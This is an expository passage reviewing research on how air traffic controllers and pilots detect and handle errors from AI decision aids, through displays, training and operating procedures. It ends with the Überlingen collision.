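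With the basic display, participants accepted about 86% of the correct recommendations and rejected 72% of the wrong ones. With the fuller display, they accepted 91% and rejected 73%. In the formula for the joint error rate, *e* is 25% for both displays, but the fuller display cut *w*, the share of correct recommendations that participants overrode, from 14% to 9%, and hardly changed *d*, the share of errors they caught. The pair's error rate fell from 17.5% to 13.5%, almost entirely because participants overrode fewer correct recommendations. With the fuller display, they also decided about a second faster and trusted the Recommender more.

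The screen contained clues to the Recommender's errors. If the Recommender had failed to account for rain on a vehicle's route, the graph lacked the rain symbol. Participants had 25 seconds to notice it was missing, while the rest of the graph made the recommendation look well supported.

In this experiment, explanations made participants more willing to agree with advice in general but did not reduce the share of errors they caught. A common objection to explanations is that they make people more willing to accept wrong advice, and other studies give this some support. Tatasciore and colleagues cite one study in which greater transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. In another, transparency helped people reject wrong advice from a tool they knew to be unreliable, but not from a more reliable one. Aviation tools will usually be reliable, so people will have less reason to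 examine their explanations.

The same experiment tested confidence labels. For about half of the participants, the Recommender marked each suggestion "highly confident" (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat confident" (right 60% of the time). These participants rejected 74% of the wrong suggestions marked "somewhat confident" but only 64% of those marked "highly confident". They also accepted more of the correct suggestions when confidence was high. The two effects cancelled out, and participants with labels did no better overall than those without. The labels in this experiment were accurate by design, but a learned system can be highly confident and wrong in conditions it was not trained on, which is when the controller most needs a warning.

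Numerical probabilities are less useful when the forecast behind them is poor. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* reports an experiment on weather hazards to flights. Compared with no display, a highly accurate risk display improved participants' risk judgements by 41% on a standard score. The improvement was 7% when the display's accuracy was closer to that of current forecasts.

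### Showing the recommendation first, or the situation

All of these displays add information to advice that the tool has already given. Another approach is to help operators understand the situation before they see any advice. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose an alternative airport when something went wrong on a simulated flight. Each pilot flew alone and used one of four versions of a tablet display, which listed nearby airports with their runways, weather, flying time and remaining fuel. Eight pilots used each version.

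| Version | During normal flight | After the problem | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | Plain table of airports | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Airports ranked, up to three recommended | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Possible problems at each airport highlighted | Highlights adjusted to the emergency | 4 of 8 |
| Both | Possible problems highlighted | Airports ranked, up to three recommended | 3 of 8 |

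The last column comes from a scenario based on a real event, in which Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. The tool's top option was nearby Hanover, which has good ground transport to Hamburg. But Hanover was filling up with other flights diverted from Hamburg, and the tool did not account for traffic. The researchers counted a pilot as relying on the tool too much if the pilot chose Hanover without considering the traffic there.

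The researchers had told the pilots that the AI did not take into account anything that was not in the table. Six of the eight pilots who saw only recommendations still overlooked traffic. The two who thought of it had both set the recommendations aside at first to work out their own options. Briefing operators on what a system leaves out may therefore help little if the display leads them straight to an answer.

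Each group had only eight pilots, so the results are uncertain. Only the recommendations group differed significantly from the pilots without AI, and the experiment can't establish that continuous support is safer than recommendations. The tool was a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. Pilots found it hard to see why it ranked airports as it did. In that respect it is a fair stand-in for a learned system, but the researchers had planned its errors.

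Highlights could also mislead pilots. The tool marked slightly wet runways at Berlin in red, and many pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways usable. One of them considered Hanover partly because of the red marking. Designers who want a display to inform without recommending need to choose both its colours and its wording carefully.

In the other two scenarios, an engine failure and a passenger's heart attack, nearly all the pilots in every group chose the airport that the tool favoured. After the engine failure, pilots with any version of the AI decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than those without it. In the medical emergency, pilots with recommendations alone were no faster than pilots with the plain table, apparently because they had to check the advice. Those with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations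 alone, although this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Several pilots had already chosen Casablanca for urgent cases, and the recommendation confirmed their plan.

Continuous support partly answers the objection that operators have no time to study explanations, because it moves some of that work to quieter periods. It works less well when events make the plan out of date. The engine failure kept pilots busy for several minutes while the aircraft flew on, and the airport closure was not the kind of emergency they had prepared for.

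The pilots' questions also suggest what the display should show. Seventeen of the 32 questions were about exactly what the figures covered, such as whether the remaining fuel included the final reserve. Only three were about why the system had made a particular recommendation.

The Mars landing experiment offers more direct evidence that seeing the situation first helps people catch errors. Srivastava and colleagues report that agreement with the less accurate AI's wrong advice fell significantly, towards 40%, as participants became more aware of the conditions. These participants also reported more mental effort, and they had no time limit. A controller in a busy sector may not be able to make that effort for every proposal.

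### Advice in the controller's own style

Controllers may also reject good advice because they would have solved the conflict another way. Researchers in the European MAHALO project examined whether an AI tool should imitate the individual controller or explain itself better. An earlier project, MUFASA, had given them some reason to expect that imitation would work. In that project, 16 controllers unknowingly received replays of their own past solutions as advice. They accepted this advice more often than advice in a different style, and responded to it faster.

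Westin, Borst and colleagues report MAHALO's main trials in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32. The controllers first solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Several weeks later they supervised a system whose advice matched the individual's habits, matched the group's habits, or came from a model that aimed for safe separation with little deviation from the route. The display showed the proposed heading alone, the heading with a diagram of safe directions and speeds, or the heading and diagram with a written explanation.

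Controllers did not always prefer personalised advice. In one Italian scenario, they agreed more with the optimised advice, while in one Swedish scenario they clearly preferred advice in their own or the group's style. The optimised model's target separation between aircraft was about 7 nautical miles in Italy and over 10 in Sweden, which may explain part of the difference. The personal models were also weak. There was too little data to train them, so the researchers built them from patterns in each controller's earlier solutions, and most controllers had not been very consistent.

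More transparency had no overall effect on the controllers' responses. But when the display showed more, controllers whose usual separation was close to the optimised model's target tended to respond as well or better, while those who preferred a different distance tended to respond worse. This effect should be expected when a display lets people see a real disagreement. Westin and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for understanding, even though it won't always increase acceptance.

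None of the trial's seven measures recorded whether controllers caught unsafe advice. The evidence for personalised advice is therefore limited to acceptance, agreement and speed, and those results are mixed. A tool that imitates a controller could also make errors harder to catch. If the controller habitually underestimates how fast a storm is moving, the tool may do the same, and its advice will look right to the controller.

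In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, their guidelines from the project, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) argue that controllers under time pressure want any workable solution and should not have to dig through layers of explanation. They suggest that showing the separation the advice aims for would be enough. That seems sensible, because a controller can quickly check one number against the traffic. But they go too far in concluding that transparency is unnecessary "as long as the system is doing the right thing", because controllers need the display to find out whether it is.

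They also recommend giving advice before the operator has decided what to do, but several pilots in the diversion study wanted it only afterwards. Good early advice saves work. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the EU's summary of MAHALO, notes that advice can also add work, since the controller has to understand it and compare it with their own plan. If the main aim is to catch errors, the diversion results favour letting operators form a view first wherever there is time.

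### When the display adapts to the pilot

A system could try to address limited attention by showing less when the operator is busy. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveCoPilot*, built a prototype that does this for a helicopter's preflight checklist. Sensors on the pilot's forehead use near-infrared light to measure changes in blood oxygen. From these changes, a classifier estimates whether the pilot's working memory, attention and perception are each underloaded, overloaded or at a good level. A language model then chooses how much guidance to give and whether to present it as text, speech or a virtual hand pointing at the next control.

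Eight licensed pilots performed nine procedures in virtual reality under three conditions: with a checklist and error alerts only, with added guidance in a random format, and with added guidance that adapted to their mental load. With adaptive guidance, a classifier rated their working memory as appropriately loaded more often. But they made about 55% more errors than with only the checklist and alerts, and about as many as with random guidance. The paper's abstract reports faster completion, but the time differences were not statistically significant.

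Pilots nevertheless spoke well of the adaptive system in interviews, and several felt that it gave them the right information at the right moment. Wen and colleagues suspect that the pilots became complacent. The sample of eight is very small, and only one was a pilot of the Black Hawk, the helicopter in the simulation. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a cockpit display by how much pilots like it.

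Adaptive systems also have a new kind of hidden state, because they respond partly to an estimate of the pilot's mental load that the pilot cannot see or check. The researchers wrote 28 rules for responding to the 27 possible combinations of three mental functions, each with three possible levels. The language model that applied the rules often confused attention problems with perception problems.

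Suppose the conflict tool hid minor warnings whenever it estimated that the controller was overloaded. It would then have two modes that could look the same, because an empty warning area could mean either that there was nothing to warn about or that minor warnings were hidden. A controller taking over the position might see more warnings than the previous one and conclude that the traffic had changed, when only the tool's estimate of the controller's workload had.

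*A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* makes two untested proposals. The first is that adaptation should move through a few predefined, reversible levels. The second is that the interface should distinguish what the system infers, what it recommends, what the pilot has authorised and what the system is carrying out. Designers could go further and exempt some information from adaptation. The conflict tool might shorten its explanations when the controller is busy, but always show its mode, the age of its data and any out-of-domain alert in the same place on the screen.

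## Can training prepare operators for AI errors they have not met?

A warning that the conflict tool's weather data is 12 minutes old helps only if the controller knows how stale data affects the tool's proposals and can separate the traffic without them. Training can build this knowledge and skill, but it cannot cover every possible error. Its value therefore depends largely on how well practice with some errors prepares controllers for others.

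Training for work with AI can have four aims, and a trainee may do well at one and badly at the rest.

| Aim | What a controller might practise | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the tool works | Explaining what its predictions are based on | Predicts what the tool will do in a new case |
| Recognising its errors | Judging a mixture of good and bad proposals | Rejects the bad ones and accepts the good ones |
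| Handling surprise | Working out what has gone wrong while traffic keeps moving | Keeps aircraft apart while looking for the cause |
| Working without the tool | Separating traffic with the tool switched off | Does as well as before the tool arrived |

### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

The simplest training is a warning that the tool can be wrong. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether a warning is enough. Twenty-four engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers taught all the students to diagnose faults by hand and told them to cross-check the aid because it could fail. During training, the aid then missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and caught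 all ten for the rest.

In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and gave no alarm for the tenth. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses during training. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second failed to respond in time. The first group had learned about as much from one real miss as the second had from training. Such training lets people make this first mistake in a simulator rather than in service.

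However, what the students learned about alarms did not carry over to diagnoses. For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, which 74% of the students accepted, with almost no difference between the groups. In a companion experiment on wrong diagnoses, also with 24 participants, people who had experienced automation failures in training checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, although some still checked too little. According to Bahner and colleagues, earlier results from this research also indicated that experiencing wrong diagnoses did not make people more watchful when the aid showed no fault.

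This behaviour is reasonable, since a missed alarm is weak evidence about the quality of a diagnosis. But a controller who has practised with missed conflicts may be unprepared for a bad manoeuvre, so instructors need to cover each main way a tool can fail. Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a taxonomy that sorts automation failures by their visible symptoms, partly to help people design training scenarios. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) added a classification with four main classes, based on how people and automation interact.

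Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested whether the effect of training lasts once the tool works well again, using 88 students and a newer version of the spacecraft simulation. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. All 88 then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had seen the earlier failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44.

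The early failure also reduced students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They still checked thoroughly after it recovered. On average, they looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for students who had not seen a failure. But students worked with the aid for only about two hours in the longest sessions, so the experiment can't show whether they would keep checking as thoroughly after months of reliable service.

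Students also checked less effectively than they appeared to. Five of the 11 who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. When the researchers stopped the simulation and questioned them, four of the five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, although the actual flow had been much lower. An instructor who watched only whether trainees opened the right displays would have passed all five. Asking trainees what value they expect before they look, and what they found afterwards, would be better.

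*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, concludes that automation bias, the tendency to rely on a decision aid too readily, "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", even in experts. The 2012 experiment is compatible with this if "prevented" means eliminated, since two students accepted a wrong diagnosis despite having seen one before. A reduction from nine errors to two would still be valuable in a control room, but licensed controllers might not benefit as much, because they would have used their tool for years rather than an afternoon.

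### Practising without knowing what comes next

A simulator experiment published in 2018 came closer to testing people on something new. Twenty airline pilots spent about 30 minutes practising engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type largely unfamiliar to them. Ten knew in advance what would fail and practised each problem several times in a row. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and the researchers mixed their problems and varied the wind, the timing and the side of the failure.

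In the main test, one engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. An aircraft with uneven thrust becomes hard to control at low speed, and adding power on the good engine makes this worse. The pilots had practised with each failure separately but had not practised landing with either. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Of the other eight pilots with predictable practice, four lost control and four landed elsewhere.

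The more successful pilots had generally taken longer to identify what had failed during training. An airline that judged the two courses by how well pilots performed in training would therefore have chosen the less effective one.

In another test from the same experiment, unpredictable practice had no clear benefit. The airspeed display gradually began to read too low, a problem that neither group had practised. Pilots with unpredictable practice took 118 seconds on average to identify it and the others took 136 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had expected no difference. Varied practice seems to have given pilots a better understanding of uneven thrust, which they could apply to a new combination of failures, but no measurable general skill at dealing with surprises. The sample was small, and the tests followed soon after the practice.

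The conflict tool's equivalent of uneven thrust is its assumption that aircraft will hold their planned routes. Instructors could have aircraft leave those routes for a different reason in each exercise, such as a storm, a sick passenger or a sudden airspace closure. Controllers who practise only with storms may learn to distrust the tool in storms without learning that the change of route causes the error.

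The nearest test with cockpit automation is a master's thesis by van Leeuwen (2020), *The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training*. Twenty private pilots experienced five failures that affected the autopilot, each of them twice. Half of the pilots learned the correct procedure before each failure. The other half first tried to solve the problem themselves, using a general routine:

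1. Notice that the autopilot is behaving abnormally.
2. Identify the faulty sensor or system.
3. Work out how the fault affects the autopilot.
4. Switch to another source of information, or use less automation if there is none.

These pilots found a solution on their own in 42% of the training scenarios, then learned and practised the preferred procedure. In four tests with new failures, they tended to react somewhat sooner and keep more of the automation working than the pilots who had learned the procedures first. In two tests with failures from the training, the pilots who had learned the procedures first tended to do better. The differences were medium-sized but not statistically significant. An experiment with ten people per group would detect a true effect of that size less than one time in five, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 64 per group. The thesis is weak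 evidence either way. The pattern is plausible, though, and if it is real, it would be a reason to teach known failures directly and use problem-solving exercises to prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones.

### Which resilient behaviours can instructors teach?

Pruchnicki, Key and Rao (2019), in *Problem Solving/Decision Making and Procedures for Unexpected Events*, reviewed about 400 publications for the FAA to find out why some crews handle unexpected events better than others. They treat resilience as a set of skills and behaviours, helped or hindered by the situation, rather than a fixed trait. If they are right, crews can learn at least part of it. The behaviours they discuss include gathering and sharing information, prioritising tasks and dividing the work. They cite a study in which crews who did these things received higher performance ratings, but the behaviours may not have caused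 the higher ratings, because better crews may do more of everything well.

Researchers had suggested measuring resilience by how quickly crews respond or how much their responses vary, but Pruchnicki and colleagues found no settled method in their review. They argue that researchers have to identify and measure specific behaviours before they can test training meant to promote them.

In a later FAA-sponsored project, Cruit, Kochan and colleagues interviewed 50 airline pilots for about an hour each (*Air Carrier Training Recommendations to Address Limitations of Pilot Procedures*, 2022). Pilots said they fly the aircraft first, then navigate, then communicate. They also described "winding the clock", meaning slowing down and thinking before acting. When no procedure fitted, they adapted one they knew, or used their knowledge of the aircraft's systems and their memory of similar events. One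 pilot worked out that smoke came from an electrical fire because of an earlier experience with one.

These accounts can help instructors choose what to teach, but Cruit and colleagues did not measure anyone's performance, and pilots generally thought they handled unexpected events well. Instructors can teach a crew to pause, divide tasks and say aloud what doesn't fit, but the evidence that this helps with an unfamiliar failure comes mostly from expert opinion and comparisons between crews. The uneven-thrust experiment, though small, gives firmer support for teaching a principle through varied cases.

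Surprise training also has to suit the kind of event. In *Startle Effect Management*, a study for EASA, Field, Boland and colleagues examined whether pilots could learn a technique to reduce the effects of startle, the involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. A silent AI error is unlikely to startle a controller when it happens. The surprise comes later, perhaps when two aircraft are already too close, so such a technique would help only after most of the available time had gone.

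### Teaching people where a model fails

Machine-learning researchers have developed onboarding methods that try to find an AI's weak areas automatically and teach them to users. Developers start with many cases for which they know the AI's answer, the person's answer and the correct one. An algorithm looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI when they shouldn't, or ignore it when it is right. A language model then describes each group by comparing its cases with others. Users practise on examples from the group, find out whether they chose well, and read the description, which serves as a rule.

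Hussein Mozannar and colleagues at MIT tested such a method in 2023. In one task, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images with the help of an AI. The onboarding might teach them, for example, to ignore the AI on pictures of motorways at night. It improved their accuracy by about 5%, but produced no clear improvement in a second task, in which people answered multiple-choice questions with help from a language model. The AI models tested are now outdated, and neither task involved trained operators or moving traffic.

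The approach would suit the conflict tool in some respects. Developers could replay past traffic, see which of the tool's proposals would have led to trouble, and compare them with the proposals controllers accepted. This could reveal weak areas that engineers had not thought to include in a manual. It would also show where controllers reject good advice, which a list of the tool's failures cannot show.

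But the algorithm can only find regions that the recorded cases cover. If the cases include no sandstorms, it will not produce a rule about sandstorms. Someone also has to check the descriptions, since a language model could attribute errors to darkness when glare from wet roads caused them. As with any briefing on errors, an update to the tool can make the rules wrong. Onboarding therefore prepares operators for errors that are new to them but already present in the developers' data.

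### Keeping the skill to work unaided

A controller who correctly rejects a proposal still has to separate the aircraft. In the first of two experiments, with 56 students, Manzey and colleagues studied how people performed when they returned to manual work after using an aid. Students whose aid had carried out the repair and stabilised the system itself did not improve at controlling the system by hand. Those whose aid only diagnosed faults or recommended actions improved about as much as students who had worked without one. All groups kept improving at diagnosis. The experiment took only a few hours, and the researchers warn that the effect may be larger in real workplaces.

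Experienced pilots seem to keep some skills longer than others. In an experiment published in 2014, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their control of the aircraft and their scanning of the instruments were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. This is worrying for air traffic control, where nearly all the work is thinking of this kind.

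Newer evidence involving AI comes from medicine. A 2025 study examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors working without the AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall.

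Refresher training may restore a lost skill, but someone who has used automation from the start may never have acquired it. Mohrmann points out that a newer training route for airline pilots cut flying time in small aircraft from 200 hours to 120 and relies more on simulators. Future controllers could similarly learn their job with a conflict tool already on the screen. They would need periods without the tool early in training, and later sessions in which they have to predict and resolve conflicts themselves. Just switching the tool off during quiet traffic would give them very little practice at this.

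### Proposals for training with AI

Several recent proposals go beyond what researchers have tested. In *Training Challenges in Human – Artificial Intelligence (AI) Teaming in Aviation*, Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026) propose that airlines add AI to competency-based training, in which instructors assess observable behaviour. Crews would face scenarios in which the AI behaves ambiguously and no answer is clearly right. They would practise saying they are unsure, describing how the output differs from what they expected, and deciding whether to challenge it. In the debriefing, instructors would also discuss what the crew did well.

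The paper reports no trial of this training. Ambiguous scenarios could be good practice for talking about doubt, which the FAA-sponsored interviews also suggest is useful. But they are a poor test of whether pilots recognise AI errors, because they have no right answer to score against. Ziakkas and colleagues also base much of their argument on AI that keeps adapting, but the first learned systems EASA intends to accept will be frozen before they enter service. Instructors could therefore collect real errors from the installed version and build exercises around them.

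Mohrmann proposes a new idea of the pilot's role, "Airmanship 2.0", in which the crew follows procedures when the situation is clear and otherwise forms possible explanations and tests them against what the aircraft is doing. He argues that existing decision routines such as FORDEC (facts, options, risks and benefits, decide, execute, check) still depend on recognising the failure. That criticism fits silent AI errors well, because nothing prompts the crew to begin the routine. His evidence comes from accidents and earlier research, not from crews trained in the new role.

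### A lesson with a silent error

One of van Leeuwen's test scenarios is a good model for a lesson. Just before a turn, the satellite navigation failed without an alert, and the autopilot flew straight on. Pilots had to notice this from the flight path and could then navigate by radio beacons. A similar lesson for the conflict tool might run as follows:

1. **Briefing.** The instructor explains that the tool predicts from planned routes and can be wrong, but does not say whether it will be wrong today.
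2. **Ordinary traffic.** All the proposals are good, including one that looks odd.
3. **Storm.** A pilot turns to avoid a cloud. The tool still predicts the old route and proposes a turn that would send a second aircraft into the first one's path. No alert appears.
4. **Pause.** The instructor stops the exercise and asks where the first aircraft will be in five minutes, according to the tool and according to the trainee.
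5. **Clear weather.** An aircraft leaves its route because a passenger is ill. The cause of the error is the same, but there is no storm to give it away.
6. **Later test.** Some weeks afterwards, in a session on another subject, the tool's wind data stops updating.

The fifth step tests whether the trainee understands the assumption behind the first error. The sixth tests an error with a different cause. The evidence so far suggests that trainees will improve more on the fifth step than on the sixth.

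A trainee could catch more errors by rejecting nearly every proposal, so catching more errors is not enough to count as learning. The formula for the joint error rate accounts for this. In the hypothetical figures used here, 10% of the proposals in the test are wrong.

| Controller | AI errors caught | Good proposals overridden | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 25% | 3% | 10.2% |
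| Afterwards, more suspicious | 75% | 10% | 11.5% |
| Afterwards, better at telling good from bad | 75% | 3% | 5.2% |

The suspicious controller catches three times as many errors as before but makes more wrong decisions overall. An organisation might still accept some unnecessary overrides, since a needless detour does far less harm than a collision. It should also record how much room was left when the controller acted, and whether the controller could explain what was wrong with the proposal and resolve the conflict unaided.

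Trainees meet many more AI errors in a simulator than in normal service, and those who expect an error will look for it. Instructors can reduce this problem by running some sessions without errors and hiding errors in exercises that have a different stated purpose. They should also compare the trained controllers with colleagues who received only a warning, and test both groups again after six months. If the difference has disappeared by then, controllers will need the training more often than every six months.

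## What can operating procedures do when the AI fails or degrades?

A controller who recognises a bad proposal still has to decide whether to reject just that one or stop using the tool, whom to tell, and how to work from then on. Procedures let an organisation decide much of this in advance, without time pressure. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which provides current US guidance for airline cockpits, recommends procedures and training but does not require them. It concerns conventional automation such as autopilots and flight computers.

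### Checking the conditions and the output

The FAA wants crews to know when not to engage an automated system, for example when a known fault could affect control of the aircraft. Controllers would similarly need to check whether to use the conflict tool at the start of each shift and whenever the weather changes. A rule such as "stop using the proposals once three aircraft in the sector have left their routes" would be easier to follow than "use with caution in storms", because the controller can count the aircraft and the action is clear. The developers would have to choose the number from test data.

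While a system is running, pilots can check whether its results make sense given everything else they know, which the FAA calls a reasonableness check. For example, an airliner needs roughly 3 nautical miles to descend 1,000 feet, so if the flight computer allows only 50 miles for a descent of 30,000 feet, the crew should look for a wrong input. The FAA suggests that pilots compare several sources if they find a discrepancy at the gate, but choose a simpler and more conservative option if they find it just before the descent.

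These checks catch only gross errors, and only if they use information independent of the tool. A controller who compares a proposal with the tool's own predicted tracks will find they agree, even in the storm, because both assume the planned routes. Comparing predicted positions with actual ones every ten minutes would be a better check. It could also reveal a slow deterioration, which involves no mode change that the controller would notice.

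### Calling out modes

ACT ARC's *Recommendation 16-3*, from an advisory committee on airline training, compares four ways for pilots to keep each other aware of mode changes: saying every change aloud, pointing to it on the display, checking it silently, and combining these methods. In trials, crews who called out every change were more aware of the modes. But observers on ordinary flights found that crews often missed or deliberately omitted callouts when busy, particularly near airports. Silent checks keep the cockpit quiet, but neither pilot can tell whether the other has made them.

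Some airlines therefore ask pilots to call out only unexpected mode changes, plus expected ones at critical moments such as a go-around. The FAA's guidance describes this approach and adds that crews should brief a pilot returning from a break on the current modes. The approach reserves effort for the changes most likely to matter, but it depends on pilots recognising which changes are unexpected, and a pilot with a wrong mental model may fail to call out an important one.

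ACT ARC considers understanding a mode's consequences more important than calling out the mode. On the Asiana flight, someone could have read out HOLD correctly without anyone realising what it meant. A callout could also name the consequence, as in "HOLD, speed is yours", but crews could learn to recite that by rote.

Procedures can also interfere with monitoring. One airline required a passenger announcement as the aircraft climbed or descended through 10,000 feet, when crews were also likely to receive new altitudes and radio frequencies. The announcement diverted one pilot's attention, and the airline dropped the requirement after reviewing its procedures. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a report by a government and industry working group, recommended better training and procedures for mode awareness in the near term, but fewer and simpler modes in the longer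 term. Where a redesign is possible, simplifying the modes is preferable to relying on procedures, because every callout takes some of the crew's attention.

### Who decides, and what to fall back on

At any moment, one airline pilot flies and the other monitors. The FAA recommends that the monitoring pilot point out a deviation, then suggest a correction, then take control if necessary. For example, the monitoring pilot might call "one dot high" when the aircraft is above the glidepath. If the pilot flying does not respond to two such challenges, an airline's procedure can require the monitoring pilot to announce "I have control" and begin a go-around. A junior pilot then doesn't have to decide, close to the ground, whether it is acceptable to overrule a captain.

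Organisations need an equally clear rule for AI advice that passes through several people, such as SMART's recommendations. If the procedure doesn't specify whether a controller can override a recommendation that managers have accepted, the controller may lose time seeking permission.

The pilot flying also needs to know which functions to switch off. The FAA gives three examples. If a computer-managed descent isn't following the intended path, the pilot can select a simpler mode that holds a chosen rate of descent. If the aircraft starts turning left when the pilot expected a right turn, and also pitches up and adds power, the pilot should immediately disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle and fly by hand. But if the automation switches to its escape commands during a wind-shear warning, it may be best to leave it alone. The FAA advises against ranking these options as fixed levels of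 automation, because pilots can combine the functions in many ways.

A fallback helps only if it avoids the part that has failed. In the storm, turning off the conflict tool's proposals but keeping its conflict warnings would not help, because the warnings would rely on the same wrong routes. A simple projection of each aircraft's current heading and speed would be a better backup. Turning off only part of the automation can also create a new mode problem, as it did when the Asiana pilot disconnected only the autopilot.

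### How much time a procedure needs

Even a good procedure fails if people cannot complete it in time. Suppose a controller has 120 seconds before two aircraft lose required separation. In that time, the controller has to detect the problem, understand it, and act, which includes giving the instruction and waiting for the aircraft to respond. The times below are hypothetical.

| Situation | Detect | Understand | Act | Total | Result |
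|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 40 s | 50 s | 45 s | 135 s | 15 s too late |
| Alert | 10 s | 50 s | 45 s | 105 s | 15 s to spare |
| Alert, but another conflict comes first | 10 s | 50 s | 90 s | 150 s | 30 s too late |
| Same two conflicts, with a "separate first, diagnose later" rule | 10 s | 15 s | 90 s | 115 s | 5 s to spare |

Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each come 4 nautical miles closer in 15 seconds, which is most of a 5-mile separation minimum. The alert therefore makes a large difference if it is reliable enough for controllers to act on. In the third row, however, the same alert is no longer enough when traffic doubles the work.

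The rule in the last row saves time because the controller needs to understand where the aircraft are going but not why the tool was wrong. The controller can leave that question to a colleague or a later investigation. The rule works only if the controller can separate the traffic without the tool, a skill that takes regular practice to keep.

### Degrading gracefully

*Towards Designing Graceful Degradation into Trajectory Based Operations* (Edwards and Lee) examines this problem for a planned form of air traffic control called trajectory-based operations. Under this system, airlines and air traffic organisations agree a flight's whole path before take-off, including when the aircraft should reach points along it. Controllers then manage flights mainly by adjusting these times, with more help from automation and smaller safety buffers. The NASA paper reviews earlier research and organises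 it into a framework, applied here to the storm.

| Part of the framework | What it covers | In the storm |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Technical faults, outside events, human performance, or a combination | Pilots leave their routes and the tool's predictions go wrong |
| Identification | Analysis before service and monitoring during it | Someone compares predicted tracks with real ones |
| Prevention and mitigation | Better design, backups, simpler airspace, forecasts | A supervisor limits traffic before the storm arrives |
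| Recovery | Keeping traffic safe with whatever still works | Controllers separate aircraft unaided while fewer enter the sector |

The parts can overlap, and prevention should begin before anything goes wrong. Identification can be difficult even without a storm, because small errors in a tool's assumptions can have large effects. If an MD-82 airliner is 10% heavier than the software assumes, it reaches the top of its climb 16 nautical miles later than predicted. There may be no fault to report, because nothing has broken. Edwards and Lee found far less research on spotting when controllers are close to their limits than on detecting technical failures.

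The most serious concern is recovery. If automation lets a controller handle more aircraft than anyone could manage by hand, a procedure to "revert to manual control" may be impossible to carry out. Suppose a controller can safely handle 15 aircraft unaided and 22 with the tool. If the tool fails with 22 aircraft in the sector, the supervisor can stop more from entering. But if one leaves each minute, the controller will still be above the manual limit for seven minutes, probably including the busiest part of the recovery.

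The definition of graceful degradation that Edwards and Lee adopt covers this period, because it requires the system to stay safe until demand has fallen to a level the remaining people and equipment can handle. An organisation could achieve this by capping traffic at 15, but it would then lose the extra capacity that justified buying the tool. It could instead keep an independent backup tool running, have a second controller ready, or arrange routes so that aircraft stay apart for several minutes without new instructions. Each of these has a cost, which the organisation should include when calculating the tool's benefits.

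### When the procedure is to obey the machine

The procedures described so far let people reject what the automation proposes, but for airborne collision avoidance the procedure is to obey it. TCAS issues resolution advisories, which are instructions to climb, descend or limit a vertical manoeuvre. If both aircraft have TCAS, their units coordinate to direct one aircraft up and the other down.

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft with a crew of two were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigator BFU, gives the times of the following events.

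| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not notice |
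| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official role on the flight, had pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller also told them that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

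Because of maintenance work, the Zurich control centre's radar was already running in a fallback mode without its visual conflict alert, and nothing on the controller's screen showed that the alert was off. The main telephone lines were down too, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the conflict could not call Zurich. The Zurich controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Written instructions about the maintenance did not explain how it would affect the equipment, and the controllers had not read them.

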